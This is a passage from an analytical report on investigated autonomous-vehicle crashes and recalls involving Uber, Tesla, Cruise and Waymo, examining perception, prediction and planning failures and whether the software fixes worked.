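At the investigators' request, Uber ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through the September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Braking that early would not have to be hard, since a deceleration of about 2.6 metres per second squared would have stopped the car.

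This is limited evidence for the repair, because Uber ran the test itself, on the one event its engineers had most reason to fix. According to the NTSB, the new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show which of them mattered. A correct label from 4.5 seconds onwards might have been enough even under the old rules. Showing that the repair works in general would require tests on many other crossings, including ones where the label still alternates.

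Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but it was then driving in Pittsburgh at 25 mph or less. At the same deceleration, a car stopping from 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph. The software could therefore brake later, when the hazard was closer and the sensors had a better view of it. The Pittsburgh result does not show that Uber could have removed the suppression in Tempe without causing more needless braking.

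### What one investigated crash can establish

Investigators used the logs to identify the stage at which the system failed. The crash proves that a car can detect a person in good time and still not brake for her, even on a road inside its domain and in a situation its developer had prepared its staff for. Better night vision would not have been enough to prevent the crash, since the sensors had detected the woman at 107 metres.

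The NTSB's investigation cannot establish how much each factor contributed. A correct forecast, an attentive operator or a working Volvo system could each have prevented the crash or made it less severe, so no single failure was the sole cause. The NTSB's ordering of these failures reflects its view that an experimental system needs a watchful human. That reasoning does not apply to a driverless taxi, which has no operator, so the developer has to supply all the protection.

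The findings also describe one company's software as it stood in March 2018. Other developers may never have used Uber's rule of ignoring an object's history when its label changed, and an end-to-end model may not label objects at all. To apply the findings to a current system, someone would have to check whether it can lose an object's history in some other way.

The crash also does not show how often the software failed. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier incidents involved a test car striking a pedestrian. Earlier encounters with jaywalkers evidently ended without injury, but this could be because the software predicted their paths, an operator braked, or the pedestrian waited. The NTSB does not say how many of those jaywalkers the software had labelled as pedestrians.

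## Other investigated crashes: trailers, buses, poles and children

Few crashes have as full a public record as the one in Tempe, but for a handful of others, an investigator, a hired consultant or the company itself has explained what the software did. Some of these explanations come from software recalls, in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA and fixes it with an update. The crashes involve Tesla, Waymo and Cruise (General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary), and most happened in situations that a designer could have listed in advance.

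### Two trailers in Florida

On a clear afternoon in May 2016, a truck turned left across a divided highway near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S drove under its semitrailer at 74 mph, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance package, which steers within the lane and holds a set speed or distance from the vehicle ahead. Shortly before dawn in March 2019, another truck was crossing a highway in Delray Beach from a farm driveway at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under its semitrailer at 69 mph, killing the driver of the car. Neither car braked or gave a collision warning.

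Perception failed in both crashes. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record in the Williston car's data that the software had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. For Delray Beach, NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) reports Tesla's explanation that the camera software did not consistently detect and track the truck, and that its output never matched the radar data. Emergency braking required both sensors to agree. This rule reduces false alarms, but it also prevents braking when either sensor misses a real obstacle. The radar may also have had difficulty with a trailer crossing at right angles, as it can with a pedestrian.

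There was time to do something. The truck in Delray Beach was 68 feet long and the car hit it just behind the middle of the trailer, so at 11 mph the truck's front had crossed the car's path about 2.6 seconds earlier. The car was then some 80 metres away. Firm braking from that moment, after a delay of half a second, would have taken off most of its speed. (This is a rough calculation from the investigators' measurements, and it assumes that the truck's speed was constant.)

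A truck crossing a highway at a junction is an easy hazard to foresee. The five miles of road around the Delray Beach site had 34 side roads and driveways, and guards at the farm estimated that 100 large vehicles went in or out every day. Tesla had foreseen this too. It described Autopilot in the owner's manual as designed for roads without cross traffic, and told the NTSB that its collision warning and emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic.

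Tesla had therefore excluded this known case from the operational design domain, which is a legitimate way to deal with a hazard. But the exclusion existed only in the manual, so a driver could switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough. The Williston car had the data to enforce the exclusion better, because its software looked up the road type to cap the speed. It classed the highway as a "preferred" road and would have allowed 90 mph.

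Tesla argues, in a statement the NTSB quotes, that such limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it and Autopilot is safe as long as the driver pays attention. The crashes partly support this argument. An attentive driver would have seen either truck, and both statements of probable cause name the car driver's inattention, along with the truck driver's failure to yield. But the argument depends on how well the system checks that the driver is paying attention. In Williston, Autopilot was active for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. In Delray Beach, it had detected no hands for 7.7 seconds, and at that speed it would not have displayed a warning until about 25 seconds had passed.

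The changes that the NTSB describes after the Williston crash concern the driver. A September 2016 update made the hands-off warnings come sooner and locked drivers out of automatic steering if they triggered too many. In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and more than two years later it had received no official reply. NHTSA closed its own inquiry, which covered 43,781 cars, and later told the NTSB that it had no plans to develop a way to check whether manufacturers impose such restrictions. Tesla and two federal agencies therefore knew about the case by 2019, but the car could still crash in the same way.

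### A bus with a hidden front half

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car perceived both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section hid the front one once the bus was in the car's lane. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, but the bus was slowing down, and the car began to brake too late.

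Cruise's software mispredicted the bus's movement because it gave more weight to a forecast for the part its sensors could not see than to the back of the bus, which was in plain view and slowing. It relied on an out-of-date history, whereas Uber's software in Tempe had discarded an object's history. It would make more sense to let a fresh measurement of the visible part overrule the forecast for the hidden part than to drop hidden objects sooner, because a car needs to keep track of a child who has just walked behind a van. Cruise does not say whether its update lets new measurements overrule forecasts in this way, only that the collision would not recur.

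Cruise describes the circumstances as rare and lists three conditions: the car first detects both sections of an articulated bus, the rear section then fully hides the front, and the bus slows down close to the car within a few seconds. But an articulated bus meets all three whenever it leaves a stop ahead of the car, straightens up and comes to a red light. That makes it a known case in a city where such buses run all day. Cruise's description is supported by the fact that the faulty software had been in use for ten weeks across 300 driving systems and had caused one collision. That count does not include occasions when the forecast was equally wrong but the bus kept moving.

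Cruise had updated every affected car within two days of the crash, so the error was evidently not hard to find after the collision.

### A utility pole and a badly towed pickup

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. Waymo's recall filing the next month, which covered 672 vehicles, attributed the collision to a combination of two errors. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", a measure of how much harm hitting an object would do, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The poles in that alley stood at road level, with no kerb.

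A damage score is useful because it lets a car drive through a drifting plastic bag without braking, but it also means that a car can detect an object and still hit it. The car had detected the pole, which was stationary and so needed almost no tracking or prediction. The error was in the damage score that perception passed to the planner. On most streets a kerb keeps cars away from poles regardless of the score, which probably helped to hide the error until a car drove down an alley without a kerb. Waymo corrected both the score and the map.

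Waymo's recall of February 2024 followed two collisions with the same towed pickup. On 11 December 2023, also in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it extended across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the pickup. Waymo said the software had mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup was persistently out of line with the tow truck. The company updated its fleet over the following month.

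Tow trucks are common, but a vehicle towed like this is rare enough to count as an edge case. Predicting its path may still not have required a special method. The pickup pointed one way and moved another, but a forecast that extended its measured motion would probably have been close to right, as it would have been for Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

The repeat collision also shows that a single odd vehicle can cause several crashes if it stays on the road. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one car misjudges the vehicle, the next is likely to misjudge it too. A risk estimate based only on how often such situations arise will miss these repeat crashes.

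### Cruise's crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with large parts of Exponent's redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used the two reports to assemble a timeline and drew his own conclusions. Cruise's chief executive called the event an "edge case" (Koopman, 2024), but the label fits some of what happened that evening much better than the rest.

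The woman crossed against the signal, passing in front of the robotaxi and then the Nissan. The robotaxi had already tracked her for half a minute. While she was in its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its prediction model forecast that she would leave the lane before it reached her. The forecast was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

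Oncoming traffic then forced the woman to stop in the Nissan's lane. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, it had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding. But its software checked each path only against the robotaxi's route, not against the other path. A person stranded between lanes of moving traffic is an ordinary hazard, and it could have led to a more ordinary crash. As Koopman says, if she had seen the Nissan coming, she might have run back in front of the robotaxi.

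The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and dropped her in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it and 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The robotaxi's tracking of her had become intermittent. It braked for "occupied space", without a stable track of a person, and sent the command only 0.25 seconds before hitting her at 18.6 mph.

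Exponent calculated that a brake command at 0.78 seconds would have avoided contact. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted two seconds before that, when the Nissan hit her. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, at least in the published version. The second fits a human driver, for whom Exponent allows two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake. Koopman objects that the analysis keeps changing its standard of comparison, allowing the robotaxi a computer's confidence when it accelerates towards a pedestrian but a human's reaction time when it brakes late.

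#### Moving off again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over, depending partly on the location of the impact. At the moment of contact, the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, and the tracking data wrongly placed her beside the car. The software therefore recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. How it classified her made no difference this time, because it treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible person.

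The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the instruction to pull over, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge. The car therefore drove on at up to 7.7 mph after standing still for less than a tenth of a second. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise her. The car stopped only because the resistance of her body made its wheels turn unevenly. Koopman, citing the Quinn Emanuel report, writes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

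Finding out what the car has hit is still not an edge case, because any fleet that drives enough miles will need to do it, and Cruise had built a subsystem for that job. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the fault could appear after a collision with a person low on the ground in the car's path. That description includes someone who has tripped in the road, not just a pedestrian thrown there. Exponent says that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

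The pedestrian was hard for the sensors to locate because she was partly underneath the car, but the design was weak because it let the car move on one uncertain estimate of her position. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, by which time it was already dragging her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Stopped robotaxis do block traffic, and Koopman suspects that public anger about earlier blockages influenced Cruise's design. But collisions with pedestrians are rare, so a short wait after each one would add very little to congestion.

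The recall covered 950 driving systems and software going back to October 2021. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in mid-October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the roadway, and it closed the inquiry with this recall. But the recall describes changes only to what a car does after a collision. It does not mention the car speeding up towards a woman in a crosswalk or disregarding a collision that its own forecasts implied.

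### A child from between queued cars

A Waymo car handled the aftermath of a collision much better in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m., the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was driving empty up a side street at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

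The car stopped almost at once and stayed there. A remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb.

Children stepping out from between vehicles at school drop-off time are clearly a known case, and the car partly handled this one. In a statement that month, Waymo said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

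That claim relies on Waymo's interpretation of its own data and on a model of human reactions that its researchers developed. The model has been peer-reviewed, but its use on this crash has not, and the NTSB has so far given no impact speed. Still, the numbers are plausible. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the computer would need to start braking only about 0.3 seconds before the person to reduce the impact speed from 14 to 6 mph, which is a modest advantage for a computer.

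The comparison, however, assumes that the hypothetical human driver approaches at the same speed as the Waymo car. The distance in which a car slows from 17 to 6 mph is enough to stop it from about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). On Waymo's figures, a car going 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl, with the same reaction and braking. The limit at that spot was 25 mph, so the Waymo car was not speeding, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Some parents would have been driving more slowly than the Waymo car and some much faster.

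NHTSA is also looking at approach speed. It is examining whether the car drove with appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* (2026). NHTSA opened the inquiry five days after the crash, and it covers a driving system used in an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB's separate investigation was still open in early September 2026, with no finding on the cause.

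### Where each system failed

The table lists the October 2023 crash twice, because its two halves differ in both cause and foreseeability.

| Crash | What the car detected | What failed | Known or rare | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston, 2016 | No sign that it identified the truck | Perception | Known | Earlier hands-off warnings |
| Tesla, Delray Beach, 2019 | The truck, inconsistently, by camera | Perception; nothing enforced the design domain | Known | Nothing that the NTSB reports |
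| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | Both sections, then only the rear | Prediction | Known | Software, within two days |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | The pickup, at an odd angle | Prediction | Rare | Software |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | The pole, with a low damage score | Perception's estimate of harm; map | Known | Software and map |
| Cruise, October 2023, impact | The woman, then "occupied space" | Prediction and tracking | Rare, though it grew out of a known hazard | Nothing in the recall |
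| Cruise, October 2023, dragging | A person or object in the wrong place | Perception after impact; rule for moving off; map | Known | Car stays put |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | The child as she emerged, by Waymo's account | Not yet established | Known | Investigation open |

Known cases outnumber rare ones in the table, but that doesn't mean they do on the road. The NTSB picks crashes that are severe or raise a new issue, and the Santa Monica collision probably wouldn't have led to two federal inquiries if a human had been driving. Recalls add milder events, but only those where a company has accepted that there was a defect. There is no public record when a car mispredicts what a bus will do but avoids a crash.

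The explanations also come largely from the companies. Even the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the Williston car's data, because no commercial tool could read them. Cruise's recall filing on the dragging listed the cause of the defect as "not reported". Koopman notes that Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA about that crash left out the dragging. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), commenting on the Quinn Emanuel report for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present the most favourable picture possible. If they do, their admissions, such as the comparison with an alert human driver, are more credible than their excuses.

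## Records of robotaxis in service: school buses, construction zones and flooded roads

Regulators' files on Waymo from September 2025 to November 2026 make it possible to check whether fixes worked across a fleet, which in-depth investigations of single crashes seldom do. In that period, the company's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and drove into flood water. Waymo filed recalls for all three problems, but more violations of the same kind followed its software updates for buses and construction zones.

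School buses, construction zones and flooded roads are all known cases. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* notes. Some of the lane closures were for construction that road authorities had planned in advance. Flooded roads are rarer, but a designer can easily foresee them.

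### The bus in Atlanta and the count in Austin

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta, Georgia, facing the right-hand side of a school bus that was letting pupils off. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out on the left, and a second arm out at the front to keep children from walking close to the bumper. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then steered round the front right corner of the bus, passed near the pupils, turned left across the front and drove down the bus's left side, past the stop arm.

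Waymo's co-chief executive called this incident an edge case. According to the motoring site GearCrushers, a Waymo spokesperson told the magazine Car and Driver that the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the sensors had no view of the lights or the stop sign from there. That might explain why the car set off, but not why it continued across the front of the bus and then along the whole side that carries the stop arm.

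NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Most of the additional cases came from Austin, Texas, where the school district's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. By late November, the district had listed 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

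The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

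Waymo refused to suspend service. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests that the company had other options, such as putting safety drivers back in the cars or using online bus-tracking apps to route the cars away from buses. As far as he knew, it had done neither. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that updates finished by 17 November had already brought the cars to "a level better than human drivers" around school buses.

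### Two rules in conflict

Waymo explained the technical cause in a recall filing of 10 December 2025, which covers 3,067 vehicles and which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

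Such a change can alter the car's behaviour even if nobody edits the rule about school buses. Suppose, as an invented example, that the planner assigns a penalty of 10 to holding up a priority vehicle and 4 to driving past a bus with its lights flashing, and that the prediction software estimates a probability *p* that the car is in the way. The expected penalty is then 10*p* for waiting and 4 for driving on, so the car waits as long as *p* is below 0.4. If new prediction software raises the usual value of *p* from 0.2 to 0.5, the car drives on. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs these factors, but its account has the same structure. The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software before August and had caused no known trouble of this kind.

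According to the filing, the updated software no longer prioritises clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. In the example, the car now waits whatever the value of *p*. This is a sensible repair for the fault that Waymo describes, and it seems to require no new ability to recognise buses, because the cars in question were already stopping or slowing for them.

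After the recall, Koopman asked whether the violations were old or new. If they were old, Waymo had either missed them or left them alone until the publicity. If they were new, the safe miles that Waymo's cars had driven on earlier software did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's filing supports the second answer. Waymo evidently did not catch the change during validation before release, although a stopped school bus is an obvious scenario to retest whenever prediction software changes.

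Waymo found the fault fairly quickly. The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. It is unclear from the filing whether this was the Atlanta incident of the same day, in which the car stopped, according to NHTSA. Engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such events, and Waymo released the update to its fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after also reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

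### Violations after the update

Reports differ on how many violations occurred after Waymo said it had updated the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district counted five such violations in November. The update was staged, so some of those cars may not have received it yet, which makes the five violations weak evidence against it. Violations after 17 November are stronger evidence, and the Washington Times (2025) reports at least three in Austin. A district spokesperson told CBS News only that a twentieth citation had come after the claimed fix.

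The totals do not match Waymo's filing either. By 5 December, the Austin district knew of 20 incidents and the Atlanta schools knew of six. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Police or school officials may not have issued a citation every time, which would account for part of the gap. Waymo may also have traced some incidents to other causes. The change of priorities would not have prevented those, though other school bus improvements in the same release might have.

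### The wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented later violation, which had a different immediate cause, happened in Austin in clear daylight at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts.

A school bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still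 out. The vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were therefore ordinary passenger vehicles, and four of them went before the robotaxi did. Waymo's defenders can fairly say that the robotaxi behaved better than the vehicles around it until a person told it to go, but it still added to the violations of a law meant to protect children.

November's update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this, because a rule that the car must wait for a bus with active signals works only if the software registers the signals as active. In this case, a human wrongly told the software that they were not.

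The incident met some of Koopman's four conditions for remote assistance. The car detected that it needed help, and it was standing still, so the agent had time to answer. But the agent either lacked a good view of the scene or misread it, and the NTSB has not yet said what the agent's screen showed. Nobody can judge from one case whether Waymo keeps such errors rare, since it has not published how often its agents answer this question or how often they are wrong.

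The design could have allowed for such errors. If an agent wrongly answers "yes", the car waits a little longer behind a bus that is about to leave anyway, but a wrong "no" sends it past children who may be stepping into the road. Because the second mistake is much worse, a developer could require more evidence for a "no", such as a second person's agreement, or could keep the car stationary for as long as its cameras detect any sign of flashing lights. Waymo apparently lets the agent decide. One argument for this is that a car requests help only when its software has low confidence, so the software's own classification is weak evidence. That argument is much stronger for an odd object on the road than for a stopped school bus, where waiting does almost no harm.

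Two days later a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus, this one on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB is investigating both incidents and the others in Austin, and has not determined the cause of any.

### Did the recall work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. The agency said it acted because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

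The agency's statement is only limited evidence against Waymo's update. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and nearly a year, or roughly nine months of school, passed between then and the query. Assuming the fleet met buses equally often throughout, the update could have cut the rate of violations by three-quarters and a majority would still have come after the remedy. So the update may well have done much of what Waymo wanted. The statement does establish that some violations continued after a recall that was supposed to have ended them. The query is also meant to find out what caused these later violations.

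Waymo's reply needs similar care, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Koopman points out that cameras on Austin's school buses revealed the cases there, whereas Atlanta's depended on a witness. Several months of school without a citation in Austin would be evidence of improvement if the cameras were working and Waymo's cars were still encountering school buses. In cities without bus cameras, a lack of citations is much weaker evidence.

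It is still unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers around stopped school buses. Peña claimed that the updated cars were better but published no figures with his claim. Koopman estimated that their record was "perhaps 10x worse", but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and does not show his working. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

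Koopman also remarks that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and that only about 2% of the drivers Austin's cameras catch offend again. The first comparison is a bit unfair, because Waymo's software drives far more miles than any person and encounters far more buses. The second is more informative, because most people seem to change their behaviour at once after a fine, whereas every car in Waymo's fleet kept the same fault until engineers found it and installed an update. Some violations continued even after the update.

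### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April, according to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026, amended 2 July). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of announced closures.

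On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed neighbouring lane where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one such ride in May, says in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

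Waymo said that in these events the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding "other freeway hazards" over staying out of the construction zone, "and/or" had failed to recognise the zone. It did not specify the hazards. A car with a slow truck ahead and fast traffic behind might, for example, treat an empty lane beyond a row of cones as the safest place to go. If something like this happened, the error resembles the one with school buses, in which the software took account of two dangers but gave too little weight to one. Failing to recognise the cones as a closure would be a perception error, which needs a different repair.

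The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. The company described the problem to Reuters as "an area of improvement" (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). Waymo says its cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, though press reports put the resumption in July.

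The incidents resumed in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from operating or testing them on freeways from 11 November. A spokesman cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of repeated incursions into zones where people were working, The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department told CBS News that these incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions.

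The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo said the encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other cities but kept its service running on ordinary streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes. It lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, if the enthusiast site AutoSpies summarised the filing correctly in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo attributed the incidents to what The Straits Times called "unusual circumstances" in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual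 traffic control*. That description is hard to accept for eleven incidents in forty days. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, an officer at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop on 8 May 2026, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A stop signal still applies when the officer is briefly out of sight, so the software needed to remember it. Uber's software in Tempe, which discarded an object's history, had a related weakness. Waymo finished updating its fleet for this fault on 6 November.

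### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but the car slowed and drove in. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 3,791 vehicles.

The car had detected the hazard but underestimated it, as did the Waymo car that hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, but to decide whether to slow or stop, the car must estimate the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface.

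The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This interim remedy shrank the operational design domain but didn't change how the cars responded to water. Such a restriction works only if the company can tell where and when a road will flood. CBS News reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because robotaxis were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the April restriction was too narrow.

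The five recalls look like this side by side.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Behaviour | Cause, by Waymo's account | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drives on past a stopped school bus | New prediction method triggered a rule against holding up buses | More violations; federal recall query |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slows for flood water, then enters it | Not given beyond the behaviour itself | Restrictions on times and places; service paused in two states in May |
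| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones | Wrong priority among hazards, failure to recognise the zone, or both | More incidents; California's freeway ban |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes | "Unusual circumstances" | Freeway driving suspended; remedy in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moves off after losing sight of a traffic officer | Other traffic hid the officer | Software updated by 6 November |

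Waymo took its cars off freeways the day after the May incidents, but in the school bus case it kept driving at school times after the Austin district had asked it to stop. The likely reason is that stopping at school times would have disrupted its business more, though Waymo has not said so. A robotaxi can usually reach its destination on ordinary streets, only more slowly, whereas the district's request covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours.

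### Why a known fault can outlast its repair

The best-supported explanation is that several faults can produce the same violation, and an update usually fixes only the one the engineers have found. The school-bus record contains at least two such faults, a wrong judgement about blocking the bus and a wrong answer from a person in Michigan. The freeway record may contain more. Cars missed signs at a closed ramp in April and drove between cones in May, and in November one tried to overtake patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A human driver would understand in each case that the road ahead is closed, but the software has to recognise this from different evidence each time. A scenario catalogue could cover all three cases with the entry "closed lane", but passing a test of one would prove little about the others.

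Koopman suggests a deeper problem, which also arose with the road worker's sign in the first section, that the meaning of a stop sign depends on what carries it. Drivers usually stop, check and go, but a stop sign on a school bus tells them to stop and stay. He expects systems that learn their behaviour end to end to struggle with such exceptions, because these are comparatively rare and follow their own rules. The recorded behaviour fits this explanation rather well, since the Atlanta car stopped and then went, which would have been correct at an ordinary junction.

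But it fits Waymo's explanation equally well, and Waymo has the logs. Koopman offers his suggestion as something for other developers to check, whether or not it is the cause here. The incidents after the update might help decide between the two explanations. If cars still stop briefly and drive on when there is no other vehicle to make way for and no human has given a wrong answer, Koopman's explanation would be much stronger.

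More training data could help with both the stop-sign problem and a simple shortage of examples, but how much it helps depends on where the data come from. A developer could record buses in an empty car park with their lights flashing and stop arms out, which would help the perception system recognise the signals from many angles. These recordings would not help a car whose software recognises the signals but then determines that the car is in the way, because the bus is parked and has no traffic around it. Waymo's account of the fault therefore suggests that staged recordings alone might not have fixed it, though no published experiment has tested this inference.

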